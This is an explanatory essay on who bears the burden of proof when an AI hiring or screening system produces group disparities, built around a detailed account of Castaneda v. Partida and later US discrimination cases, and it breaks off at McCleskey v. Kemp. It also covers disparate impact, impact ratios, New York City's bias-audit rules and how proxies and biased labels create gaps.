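# Castaneda v. Partida and the Burden of Proof for Group Disparities in AI Decisions

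## The legal and technical terms the question depends on

The burden of proof for group disparities in AI decisions determines who must explain a gap in outcomes between groups, and who loses if the explanation is missing or weak. Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen job applications. The system passes 30% of applicants from group A and 18% from group B, and nobody outside the company knows why. An unsuccessful applicant from group B may be able to get the two percentages, but she cannot see the model, the data behind it or the other applicants' scores.

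The question is whether a statistical gap between groups alone obliges anyone to explain it, and what follows if they do not. The US Supreme Court gave one answer in Castaneda v. Partida (1977), where it treated a large gap in who was called for grand jury service as enough to presume intentional discrimination unless the state explained it. That constitutional ruling concerned a state and does not by itself bind a private software company. Extending its procedure to AI developers is a proposal, but some related rules of US employment law are already in force, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

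A disparity is a difference between groups in how often they receive a given outcome, whatever its cause. The difference between the 30% and the 18% is a disparity even if it has an innocent explanation.

### The prima facie case and the two burdens

A prima facie case is evidence sufficient to support a finding for the claimant if the other side offers no answer. If "30% against 18%" falls short of that, the company can win without responding. If it is enough, a company that stays silent risks losing, and under some doctrines it will lose, because the prima facie case also raises a presumption that the court must follow until the company rebuts it. The U.S. Supreme Court described such a presumption in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), in which a halfway-house officer alleged that his employer had dismissed him because of his race. Once the employee makes out a prima facie case,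 the Court explained, he wins unless the employer offers an explanation.

What a party must do to come forward depends on which burden has shifted to it. The burden of production is the duty to put forward evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court on a point, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Lawyers use "burden of proof" for either, which causes much confusion. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* uses the phrase for the burden of production, while the U.S. Supreme Court used it for the burden of persuasion in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005).

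Schaffer also happens to show the burden of persuasion deciding a case. An administrative judge first placed it on the boy's parents and ruled for the school district. A federal court then held that it belonged to the district. The judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. (The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents.)

Now suppose that the hiring gap counts as a prima facie case and that only the burden of production moves to the company. The company submits an engineer's sworn statement that the screen scores relevant experience and that group B's applicants had less of it. The company meets its burden if this evidence, taken as true, would support a finding that discrimination was not the cause. In Hicks the Court held that such evidence rebuts the presumption "whether ultimately persuasive or not", and that the employee must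 still prove discrimination. Even a judge who rejects every reason the employer gave need not find for the employee. Hicks follows the default in federal civil cases. Under Rule 301 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Committee on the Judiciary, 2024), a presumption shifts the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion, unless a federal statute or another of the rules provides otherwise.

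If the burden of persuasion shifts to the company, the engineer's statement probably isn't enough, because the company has to convince the court that the explanation is true. It would want to present the scores, the experience data and an analysis showing that equally experienced applicants from both groups pass at similar rates. If the court is still undecided after seeing that evidence, the applicant wins.

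One rule only requires the company to give her an explanation, which she must then discredit with whatever evidence she can find, while the other requires the company to prove its explanation.

In US courts, the party seeking relief ordinarily carries the burden of persuasion, and in Schaffer the U.S. Supreme Court called decisions that place the entire burden on the other side from the outset "extremely rare". The parents' best argument against that rule was that it is unfair to make a litigant establish facts that only the opponent knows. The Court took this argument seriously but thought Congress had already addressed the problem by giving parents a right to the school's records and to an independent evaluation of their child.

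Claimants against an AI system seem worse placed. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes people with less money, less expertise and little knowledge of the model, facing developers who guard models and training data as trade secrets. When one side holds nearly all the evidence, the burden of persuasion determines which side is harmed by gaps in the record, and in a dispute about a proprietary model a lot may be missing. The burden may therefore matter more in these disputes than the Court's remark in Schaffer, that very few cases end in an exact tie, might suggest.

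### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The company's burden of explanation depends on the kind of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and in US law it requires intent. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others and is not adequately justified. A protected trait is a characteristic that a statute prohibits as a basis for decisions, and a protected group is the people who share one. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover further traits, such as disability.

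Choosing the screen's inputs in order to keep group B out is disparate treatment. If the company adopted an experience score without considering group B, an applicant can claim only disparate impact. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer, even one acting in good faith, may not use a practice that excludes Black applicants and has no demonstrable relation to job performance. European law has a close equivalent called indirect discrimination.

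Most disputes about AI concern disparate impact because, as Cen and colleagues note, it is hard to ascribe intent to a model. They mention two possible exceptions: systems that take a protected trait as an input, and newer "reasoning" models whose output seems to include something like a stated intention. The presumption in Castaneda, however, was of *intentional* discrimination. Applying the same steps to a hiring model therefore means presuming either that somebody intended the gap, which will often be false, or something other than intent.

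In a 1991 amendment to Title VII, Congress set the order of proof for disparate impact in employment. The claimant must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative is another practice or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Congress defined "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so an employer already carries the heavier burden when justifying a practice, and the engineer's bare statement would be a poor way to meet it.

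Before the employer must offer any justification, the applicant has to show that the screen, rather than another part of the hiring process, caused the gap, unless she can show that the parts cannot be separated for analysis. Title VII also does not require an employer to prefer members of a group merely because its workforce does not mirror the surrounding population.

### Measuring the gap

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome, which is 0.30 for group A and 0.18 for group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so group B's is 0.18/0.30 = 0.60. If the two groups were the same size, six members of group B would receive the favourable outcome for every ten members of group A who did.

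Both measures are in official use. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which governs automated hiring tools in the city, includes an example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The selection rates are 48% and 47%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. The tool also selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the Black applicants' impact ratio is 0.84.

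Some tools give only scores, with no pass or fail result. For these, the department uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the whole sample's median. In its example, a tool rates "culture fit", and 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82.

An impact ratio does not show how many people it is based on. If 9 of 50 people in one group pass and 15 of 50 in another do, the ratio is 0.60. It is also 0.60 if 900 of 5,000 and 1,500 of 5,000 pass, but chance could far more easily produce the gap between the smaller groups. An analyst therefore needs a threshold to decide whether 0.60 is low enough to matter and a statistical test to rule out chance.

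A bias audit measures a system's outcomes across protected groups, and it can be done by the developer, the deployer or an outsider. New York requires an outsider who had no part in building or using the tool and has no financial interest in the companies that do. The audit must report at least the rates, the ratios and the number of people whose group is unknown, but it need not cover causes. A company could therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.60 on its website and comply fully with that part of the rule without telling applicants the reason for the disparity.

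### How a scoring model produces a gap

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines the tools it regulates by their "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. To build a typical screening tool, a developer collects records of past applicants and gives each a label, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as "hired" or "rated highly after a year". Training finds the combination of inputs that best predicts the label. The model then scores each new application, and someone chooses a cut-off. Applications that score above it go to a recruiter, and the rest go no further.

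The same model can produce very different impact ratios at different cut-offs. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and group B's curve sits about 0.39 standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's spread) lower, a cut-off that passes 30% of group A passes 18% of group B. Lowering the cut-off until 70% of group A passes lets about 55% of group B pass, for a ratio of 0.79. Raising it until only 5% of group A passes reduces group B's rate to about 2.1%, for a ratio of 0.42. An employer cannot close the gap by giving group B a lower cut-off, because *Title 42, § 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, which now contains this part of Title VII, forbids different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests.

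But why would group B's curve sit lower in the first place? Nobody has to want it to.

The labels may be skewed. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, describes a British medical school that used a program to select students in the 1980s. The school had built the program from earlier admission files. The staff who made those decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias. Similarly, a model trained on the label "hired" learns whom the company used to hire, which may differ from who can do the job.

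An input may also act as a proxy, meaning that it correlates with the protected trait. Postcode is the standard example, since people of one ethnicity often live near each other. A firm can use a proxy on purpose, but training can also produce a model that relies on one without anyone intending it, if the proxy helps to predict the label. Deleting the trait from the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that group disparities will disappear. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites COMPAS, a tool that parts of the US justice system use to predict reoffending. It takes neither ethnic origin nor skin colour as an input, but Angwin and colleagues found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely to be classed as higher risk than white defendants who did not reoffend.

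The groups may also really differ in the qualification the screen measures. If the job needs a forklift licence, and 30% of group A's applicants hold one against 18% of group B's, a perfectly accurate screen will have an impact ratio of 0.60. The company would still have to show under Title VII that the licence requirement is job related, but that should be easy for a warehouse job.

All of these can produce the same two percentages. Telling them apart requires the labels, the inputs and the individual scores, which the company may never have examined. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that indirect discrimination can stay hidden from both the organisation and the victim.

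### Developer and deployer

"The company" has so far stood for two organisations, the developer and the deployer. The developer builds or supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it to make or support decisions about people. An employer that builds its own screen is both. More often, an employer buys the screen from a vendor, and each holds part of the explanation. The vendor knows what the labels were and which inputs the model takes, while the employer knows what the job requires, who applied and, usually, why the cut-off was set where it is.

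Existing duties fall mostly on the deployer. In New York City, an employer or employment agency may not use a tool without a recent audit, though the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection illustrates the rule with an employer that asks the vendor for an audit and a vendor that gives the auditor data from several employers. The U.S. Congress likewise wrote the Title VII burdens for a "respondent", a term that covers employers, employment agencies, labour organisations, certain training committees and federal bodies but does not name software suppliers. A claimant will therefore often be suing the employer while the training data belongs to a vendor outside the case, and Cen and colleagues warn that this can make the information even harder to obtain.

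## How the Court reasoned in Castaneda v. Partida

In Castaneda v. Partida, too, the people who could have explained the disparity, the jury commissioners of Hidalgo County, did not testify. The county is on the Texas border with Mexico, and the commissioners chose the citizens from whom it formed its grand juries. A grand jury decides whether the prosecution has enough evidence to bring a charge, and a separate trial jury hears the case afterwards.

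### The county and its lists

Texas selected grand jurors through a "key man" system, in which commissioners used their own judgment to choose candidates. The other main method among the states was a random draw. A Texas district judge appointed three to five commissioners, who picked 15 to 20 people from different parts of the county. The judge checked the candidates' legal qualifications only after they came to court. A grand juror had to be a citizen and a qualified voter, able to read and write, "of sound mind and good moral character", and free of felony convictions and pending charges. The first twelve to pass became the grand jury.

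In March 1972 a grand jury formed in this way indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary with intent to rape. A trial jury convicted him, and he received an eight-year sentence. He then asked for a new trial, arguing that the county discriminated against Mexican-Americans in choosing grand jurors. He testified about discrimination in the area and presented figures from the census and the county's own records. In 1970 the county had 181,535 residents, of whom 143,611 (79.1%) had Spanish as a family language or a Spanish surname. The courts assumed these residents were Mexican-American. From 1962 to 1972 the county summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 (39%) had Spanish surnames. The yearly share ranged from 29.7% in 1964 to 52.5% in 1972. Exactly half the people on the list that produced Partida's grand jury had Spanish surnames.

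The State offered no evidence in reply, but the trial judge still refused a new trial. On appeal, in *Partida v. State* (1974), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that Partida had not made out a prima facie case. It reasoned that what had happened ten years earlier was irrelevant because only the March 1972 grand jury had indicted him.

Partida next petitioned for habeas corpus, which asks a court to review whether a prisoner's detention is lawful. His formal opponent was Claudio Castaneda, the sheriff who held him. Judge Reynaldo Garza of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found a "bare" prima facie case but thought the State had rebutted it, largely because Mexican-Americans were the "governing majority" in the county. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed his decision in 1975. On 23 March 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Fifth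 Circuit by five votes to four, in an opinion by Justice Harry Blackmun. The courts considered nearly the same figures but disagreed about what the State had to do in response to them.

### What Partida had to show

Partida relied on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, and a disparity alone does not violate it. The U.S. Supreme Court had held this a year earlier in Washington v. Davis, and Blackmun repeated the rule. Partida therefore had to prove purposeful discrimination, without a witness to anyone's motives. Blackmun let him rely on a three-part showing: a distinct group, substantial underrepresentation over a significant period, and a selection procedure that is open to abuse or not racially neutral.

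The requirement of a distinct group comes from *Hernandez v. Texas* (1954). Texas argued that the Equal Protection Clause recognised only two classes, white and Black. The Court disagreed and treated the existence of a separate class as a question of local fact. The evidence from Jackson County included a segregated school for the first four grades, a restaurant sign reading "No Mexicans Served", and a courthouse toilet marked "Colored Men" and "Hombres Aqui". By 1977, Blackmun considered it no longer open to dispute that Mexican-Americans were a distinct class.

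To show underrepresentation, the defendant compares the group's share of the total population with its share of the people called to serve, over a significant period. Lawyers would now call the total population the comparison pool, meaning the people against whom the selected group is measured. If 79.1% of the county is Mexican-American, a random list of 20 people contains about 16 Mexican-Americans on average, and a list with ten or fewer turns up roughly four times in a thousand. One such list can have an innocent local cause, but eleven years of them are harder to attribute to chance.

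The Court called this method of proof the "rule of exclusion". In Hernandez the exclusion was total, since none of the more than 6,000 jurors who served over 25 years had a Mexican or Latin American name. Later cases extended the rule to groups that were present in unexpectedly small numbers. Blackmun explained the idea in footnote 13 and called it "not at all complex". A large enough disparity is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If nobody then produces evidence to the contrary, a court must conclude that race or some other class-related factor entered into the selection. The challenger therefore only has to show that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the court does not consider other innocent explanations that the State has not offered.

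The Hidalgo procedure was open to abuse because the commissioners had wide discretion and could tell from surnames who was probably Mexican-American. The opinion is less clear about whether Partida had to show this at all. Blackmun wrote that a defendant has a prima facie case once he "has shown substantial underrepresentation of his group", which seems to require only numbers. But he also wrote that the procedure "supports" the presumption, and he credited the "combined force" of the statistics and the subjective method. Five years earlier, in Alexander v. Louisiana (1972), the Court had expressly declined to rest a prima facie case on statistical improbability alone. This question may matter a lot for AI systems. A bias audit like New York's supplies selection rates, but if the procedure matters too, a claimant would also need evidence about how the tool was built or used.

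### The earlier cases as benchmarks

Blackmun compared the disparity in Hidalgo County with disparities the Court had already accepted as evidence of discrimination, rather than setting a numerical threshold. In *Whitus v. Georgia* (1967), commissioners had worked from a tax digest with separate sections for white and Black taxpayers. *Jones v. Georgia* (1967) and *Sims v. Georgia* (1967) involved similar facts. In *Turner v. Fouche* (1970), commissioners in a Georgia county had struck 178 voters from consideration as "unintelligent" or not "upright", and 171 of them were Black. The Court could therefore trace part of that disparity to the one stage at which the commissioners had used subjective judgment.

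Blackmun used Alexander mainly for its holdings on procedure and burdens of proof. In that case, the jury commissioners of Lafayette Parish, Louisiana, attached a card showing race to each candidate's papers before sorting them. Black residents made up 21% of the adults, 14% of those who returned a questionnaire, 7% of the 400 people on the final list and 5% of the defendant's panel of 20. None of the 12 grand jurors who indicted him was Black.

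| Case | Share of the comparison pool | Share of those selected | Gap in percentage points | Selected share divided by pool share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 60% of residents | 37% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Whitus | 27.1% of taxpayers | 9.1% | 18 | 0.34 |
| Sims | 24.4% of taxpayers | 4.7% | 19.7 | 0.19 |
| Jones | 19.7% of taxpayers | 5.0% | 14.7 | 0.25 |
| Alexander | 21.1% of adults | 6.8% | 14.3 | 0.32 |
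| Castaneda | 79.1% of residents | 39% | 40.1 | 0.49 |

Blackmun subtracted each group's share of the jury lists from its share of the pool, and on that measure Hidalgo County has the largest gap of the six cases. Dividing the two shares instead makes Hidalgo look milder than every case except Turner. Mexican-Americans appeared on the lists at about half the rate their numbers would predict, while Black taxpayers in Sims appeared at about a fifth. Subtraction also limits how large the gap can be for a small group, since a group that makes up 20% of the pool cannot have a gap of more than 20 points, however thoroughly a county excludes it. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought the Hidalgo figures came nowhere near the exclusion in the earlier cases. He and Blackmun could both be right about the numbers, because the two measures rank the cases differently.

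Two years later, in Rose v. Mitchell (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the three-part showing and found that two Black defendants had not made it, so the burden never shifted to the state. The defendants had challenged the way judges in a Tennessee county chose grand jury foremen. Two former foremen testified that they had never known of a Black foreman, and the current one did not know whether there had been any. But nobody had established how many foremen the judges had appointed in the relevant years. Without that total, the Court could not tell whether even zero Black foremen was significant, since none out of three is much weaker evidence of discrimination than none out of thirty.

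### The calculation in footnote 17

Blackmun set out the statistics in footnote 17. If the commissioners had drawn 870 names at random from the whole county, each draw would have had a 0.791 probability of producing a Mexican-American. The number of Mexican-Americans drawn would then follow a binomial distribution, which describes how many times an outcome occurs in a fixed number of independent draws.

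- Expected number: 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688
- Standard deviation: √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) = √143.8 ≈ 12
- Gap between expected and observed: 688 − 339 = 349
- Gap in standard deviations: 349 ÷ 12 ≈ 29

The standard deviation measures how far random draws typically differ from the expected number. About 95 in every 100 random drawings of this size would produce between 664 and 712 Mexican-Americans. Blackmun wrote that for such large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist suspect that the drawing was not random. Critics later objected to the looseness of this rule of thumb. The gap in Hidalgo County was 29 standard deviations, and Blackmun put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at less than 1 in 10^140.

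He also checked the two and a half years when Judge Jose Alamia, who had picked the commissioners in Partida's case, was in charge. Of the 220 people the county summoned in that time, 100 were Mexican-American. The expected number is about 174 and the standard deviation about six, so the gap of 74 is more than 12 standard deviations. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance is below 1 in 10^25. Garza had assumed that a shorter period would undo the prima facie case, but the data from this period still supported it.

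Most of the drop from 29 to 12 standard deviations under Alamia comes from the smaller sample, because the number of standard deviations depends on the sample size as well as how wide the gap is. Mexican-Americans were 45.5% of those summoned in his period. If the county had summoned 870 people at that rate, the gap would still have been about 24 standard deviations.

The 1 in 10^140 is the probability of seeing so few Mexican-Americans if the commissioners had drawn names at random from the population, not the probability that the county was innocent. Nobody claimed that the draw was random, and Texas law required the commissioners to select people. Commissioners who picked citizens they knew and trusted could fail this test by a wide margin without wishing to exclude anyone. The calculation rules out luck, which was probably the least plausible explanation to begin with.

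### Why the State's rebuttal failed

Alamia, the State's only witness, testified about how he chose the commissioners and what he told them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit noted that he had looked for a balance of ethnic origin, race, sex and age among the commissioners but had not told them to look for the same balance among grand jurors. He agreed that the lists did not represent the county's ethnic make-up but offered no explanation for the disparity.

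The State did not call any of the commissioners to testify. Blackmun found this inexplicable, since only they could describe how they had chosen the names. He wanted evidence about "the way in which the commissioners operated and their reasons for doing so". He cited Swain v. Alabama (1965), in which commissioners had explained their procedures in detail, as an example of useful testimony.

A commissioner who only swore that race had played no part would not have helped the State much. In footnote 19, Blackmun noted that the Court had rejected such denials several times. Five commissioners in Hernandez had testified that they only wanted the best-qualified people, and the Court answered that accepting such general assertions would make the constitutional guarantee illusory. In Jones, the Georgia Supreme Court had relied on a presumption that public officers do their duty. The U.S. Supreme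 Court reversed in a short opinion because that presumption did not explain the gap between 19.7% and 5%.

An official's denial is evidence of what that person intended, but it doesn't change the disparity. The Court took this idea further in Hernandez, where it wrote that the result "bespeaks discrimination, whether or not it was a conscious decision" by any individual commissioner. It repeated the sentence in Alexander. The wording is odd for a violation that requires purpose, and it suggests that the Court cared more about how the selection system worked than about what any individual was thinking.

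The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals ruled against Partida because the record did not show how many Mexican-American residents were non-citizens, migrant workers, illiterate, of bad character or under indictment. Blackmun quoted the same passage, italicized the words about the record, and held the missing facts against the State. The evidence was equally thin in both courts, but they disagreed about which side had to supply what was missing.

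Blackmun concluded only that the State had not explained this disparity. He wrote that he was not saying such disparities "could never be explained in another case". A fairly good explanation may have been available in this one. Garza had suggested that the commissioners came from the higher social classes and chose people like themselves, while Mexican-Americans were concentrated at the lower end of the economic scale. The Texas Observer (1977), a month before the ruling, joked that the main qualification for a Hidalgo grand juror was a good record of paying country-club dues. It described a study, made for a trial after a 1971 riot in the town of Pharr, that had found much the same imbalance over ten years and had looked at the jurors' social status.

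If that account is right, social standing was a proxy for ethnicity, much as a postcode can be in a screening model. Blackmun declined to decide whether such economic discrimination would be enough by itself for a prima facie case. The theory did not help the State either, because no commissioner testified that he had chosen people by their social standing.

### The "governing majority" argument

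The facts that most helped the State, which Powell listed in his dissent, were about who ran Hidalgo County. Alamia was Mexican-American, and so were three of the five commissioners, ten of the 20 people on the list, five of the 12 grand jurors (including the foreman), and seven of the 12 trial jurors who convicted Partida. Mexican-Americans also held most of the county's elected offices and judgeships. In every earlier jury case before the Court, white officials had controlled the selection. Garza had drawn the natural inference that people who can choose whomever they want are unlikely to discriminate against their own group.

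Powell also argued from the case law. He said that a defendant may complain when a county keeps members of his group off a jury because courts assume that jurors tend to favour their own group, so excluding them hurts him. The same assumption, he reasoned, makes it improbable that a mostly Mexican-American commission would set out to exclude Mexican-Americans. He would have held only that the statistics, "without more", did not prove deliberate exclusion here, not that it could never happen.

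Blackmun replied that human motivation is too complex for a court to presume, as a matter of law, that people will not discriminate against members of their own group. He added that the county's politics showed nothing about how the commissioners worked. No one knew how long Mexican-Americans had been the governing majority, or how much power their offices carried.

Justice Thurgood Marshall joined Blackmun's opinion and wrote separately to attack Powell's. He cited social-science research on members of minority groups who respond to prejudice by distancing themselves from the group, especially after gaining some success. Marshall added that even if Powell's view of human nature were sounder, the Court should not base a constitutional ruling on generalisations about minorities. It had to consider how these particular commissioners had acted, and he argued that the only reliable way to find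 out was for the State to present testimony. Powell replied that it was inappropriate to call almost 80% of a county a "minority group", and that Marshall was speculating about the psychology of people he had never met. Both justices' accusations of stereotyping had some merit.

Neither theory of human nature seems necessary to resolve the dispute. Partida's figures cover 11 years, and the March 1972 commission was the only one whose make-up anyone had established. The gap exceeded 12 standard deviations even in the two and a half years under Judge Alamia, who testified that he tried to appoint more Mexican-Americans than members of other groups as commissioners. One can take this as proof that shared ethnicity was no safeguard, but Powell could fairly take it as a sign that something other than hostility caused the gap, since it persisted despite the judge's efforts. As Marshall argued,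 only the commissioners could have settled the question.

### Burger on the comparison pool

Chief Justice Warren Burger, whose dissent Powell and Justice William Rehnquist joined, argued that the figures should have started from the population *eligible* for grand jury service. Partida had counted everyone, including children. Among adults, the share with Spanish surnames was 72%. Texas also required literacy, and 22.9% of the county's Spanish-surnamed residents over 25 had no schooling. Partida had offered no figures on the other qualifications. Burger did not think a claimant should be able to produce "patently overinclusive figures" and make the State correct them.

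Burger also thought it indefensible to judge what looked to him like a representative grand jury by practices from some ten years earlier. The September 1971 list had been 70% Mexican-American and the January 1972 list 55%. The 1960 census had not counted Spanish-surnamed residents separately, so nobody could tell whether 79.1% was the right figure for the early years. Blackmun admitted he was assuming the figure had stayed constant.

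On eligibility, the majority reasoned that because the judge tested literacy and the other qualifications only after the commissioners had made their list, an unbiased list should have included people of every level of education. If the commissioners had been screening for literacy, the majority said, the State should have called them to explain how. The State's lawyer first raised the education figures at oral argument in the Supreme Court. Blackmun added that even if the pool were 65% Mexican-American, the gap would be far too large to be explained by chance, though he preferred not to rely on that figure.

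Even with Burger's corrected figure of 72%, the gap is about 22 standard deviations. The Mexican-American share of the pool would have to fall to an average of about 44% over the 11 years for 339 out of 870 to be within three standard deviations of the expected number, and nobody suggested a figure close to that.

His objection is stronger as a point about who should have to establish the eligible population. In most cases the gap is small enough that the choice of pool matters, and the party with that burden may lose for lack of data. Beale (1984), in *Integrating Statistical Evidence and Legal Theory*, read the majority as deliberately easing the challenger's task. On her reading, total-population figures are enough for a prima facie case, and the burden then moves to the prosecution, which may have better access to the relevant data. She also found lower courts that confined Castaneda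 to its facts when the government had raised eligibility in time and supported it with evidence.

### Powell and Stewart on intent

Powell accepted that the disparity had not come about by chance, but he denied that it must therefore have come from a purpose to discriminate. He thought the Hidalgo figures more likely resulted from neutral causes that happened to affect one group more. He pointed out that a State could lawfully require all its grand jurors to be lawyers familiar with criminal law, even if the rule left some groups with very few seats. Partida had a right to a grand jury from which the State had not deliberately and systematically excluded Mexican-Americans, but the jury did not have to mirror the county's population.

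This is the most serious objection to the ruling, and Blackmun's arithmetic does not answer it. He pointed instead to the missing testimony, reasoning that the State knew how the commissioners had chosen grand jurors, or could easily have asked them, and that a court may draw an inference when the party with the facts does not present them. That seems reasonable against a State that could call its own commissioners, but it would be weaker against a party that did not know why the gap had arisen. Powell conceded in a footnote that the Court had accepted less extreme statistics in jury selection than in other equal-protection cases.

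Justice Potter Stewart dissented in one paragraph. An appeal court accepts a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are "clearly erroneous", and Stewart did not think Garza had clearly erred in finding no intentional discrimination. Powell agreed, and felt a "sense of unreality" when justices in Washington inferred from statistics that the Mexican-Americans in charge of a remote border county were discriminating against themselves. Alamia and Garza were both Mexican-American and knew the county, and neither saw any basis for the claim. Their local knowledge deserves some weight, but Garza had heard no more from the commissioners than the justices had. His doubts about the census figures rested partly on his own impressions, as Blackmun observed, and his main reason for finding no discrimination was a general view of how people treat their own group.

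### Which burden moved to the State

Blackmun wrote that Partida's showing "shifted the burden of proof to the State". If he meant the burden of persuasion, Texas had to convince the court that neutral criteria had produced the lists. The wording in Alexander supports that reading, because the State there had to rebut the presumption "by showing that permissible racially neutral selection criteria and procedures" had produced the result.

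Powell read the rule as shifting only the burden of production to the State, which could meet it in part with judicially noticed facts, which a court accepts without formal proof. Once the State met that burden, the presumption no longer applied, and the defendant had to prove deliberate exclusion on all the evidence. Powell thought Alamia's testimony, together with the known facts about who held office in the county, easily met the State's burden.

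The majority never answered Powell on this point. Marshall quoted, without objecting, Powell's view that the ultimate question was whether Partida had demonstrated deliberate and systematic exclusion by a preponderance of the evidence. So at least one of the five justices in the majority may have thought the burden of persuasion stayed with the defendant throughout.

The result doesn't show which burden shifted to the State, because a State that explains nothing can lose under either rule. Suppose a commissioner had testified that he chose people he knew from church and business, and that few of them were Mexican-American. Under Powell's rule, this testimony would probably have been enough to leave Partida with the burden of proving discrimination. If the burden of persuasion had shifted, the State would also have had to convince the court that the commissioners' habits, not ethnicity, explained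 the 39% figure.

Still, the jury cases require more than the ordinary burden of production described in Hicks. A commissioner's sworn denial of discrimination would meet that burden, but the Court has refused to accept such denials since at least the 1930s. Whatever the burden in Castaneda is called, the State could meet it only with evidence that explained the disparity.

The State did not have much to lose if it failed. Under the usual remedy, as the Court described it in Rose, a court overturns the conviction and quashes the indictment, but the State may indict the defendant again through a properly chosen grand jury and use all the same evidence at a second trial. No commissioner had to pay damages, and the Court did not have to decide which commissioners, if any, had discriminated.

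## What a disparity can prove in later US law

Texas could indict Partida again, so the presumption of discrimination in Castaneda had little consequence for the State. In later cases, inferring discrimination from a disparity could make an employer liable for years of back pay or stop a state from carrying out a death sentence, and the Supreme Court became more careful about drawing that inference.

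US law now uses disparities in two ways. In claims under the Equal Protection Clause and disparate-treatment claims under Title VII, a disparity is evidence of intent to discriminate. In disparate-impact claims, the employer must justify the practice behind the disparity, even if no one intended to discriminate. Since April 2025, the federal government has been trying to abolish this duty to justify or turn it into another way of detecting intent.

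### Teamsters and Batson

Ten weeks after Castaneda, the Court drew a similar inference about hiring. In International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States (1977), the federal government accused a national trucking company of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. The two groups made up about 9% of the company's 6,472 employees but held only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance jobs, or 0.7%. Justice Stewart, who had dissented in Castaneda, wrote in the Court's opinion that an employer who hires fairly will in time have a workforce that roughly resembles the local community, so a large unexplained imbalance is a sign of intentional discrimination. The company objected to the government's figures, but Stewart thought its real problem was "the inexorable zero", meaning that, with one exception, it had not regularly employed a Black long-distance driver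 before 1969.

The government also had witnesses, who described more than 40 specific instances of discrimination, so it was unclear whether the numbers would have been enough without their testimony. A month later, the Court said in Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977) that gross disparities alone can be prima facie proof in a proper case.

In Teamsters, the government first had to persuade the court that discrimination was the company's regular practice, and the company could answer that the evidence was inaccurate or insignificant. Once this evidence about the group established a discriminatory practice, the court would presume that the company had turned away each minority applicant because of it. The burden of persuasion then shifted to the company, which had to prove a lawful reason for each rejection.

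In Batson v. Kentucky (1986), the Court adapted the approach of its grand jury cases to the way lawyers select trial jurors. A prosecutor in a burglary case had used peremptory challenges, which let a lawyer reject potential jurors without giving a reason, to remove all four Black people from the panel. Swain v. Alabama had required a defendant to show such strikes in case after case, but Batson let him rely on evidence from his own trial alone. Powell wrote the opinion and drew on Castaneda, although he had dissented in that case.

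The defendant first points to circumstances that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of strikes against one group. The prosecutor must then give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether the strikes were discriminatory. As in the grand jury cases, a bare denial is not enough. With only four strikes, a calculation like the one in Blackmun's footnote 17 is not very informative, but the prosecutor is in the courtroom and can answer at once, so asking for a reason takes little effort.

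Even a weak explanation may be enough to answer the challenger's initial case. In Purkett v. Elem (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a man from the jury for his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. The Court held that this reason met the prosecutor's burden because it was race-neutral, and that it didn't have to be plausible at this stage. The burden of persuasion stays with the challenger throughout. Under the same rule, a developer could answer a gap of 30% against 18% by naming almost any input other than race.

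A challenger can still discredit a weak reason by showing that the other side didn't apply it consistently. In Miller-El v. Dretke (2005), Texas prosecutors had struck 10 of the 11 eligible Black panel members. The Court found that some of their stated reasons applied equally to white panel members they had kept. It could make that comparison because the record contained all the panel members' answers. To make the same comparison for a hiring model, a rejected applicant would need the other applicants' inputs and scores, which they usually can't get.

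### Why the Court refused the inference in McCleskey

In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), the Court refused to infer intent from statistics much more sophisticated than Partida's. A jury in Fulton County, Georgia, had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. He relied on the Baldus study, in which David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. For each case, they recorded the outcome, the race of the defendant and victim, and some 230 other facts that might explain the sentence.

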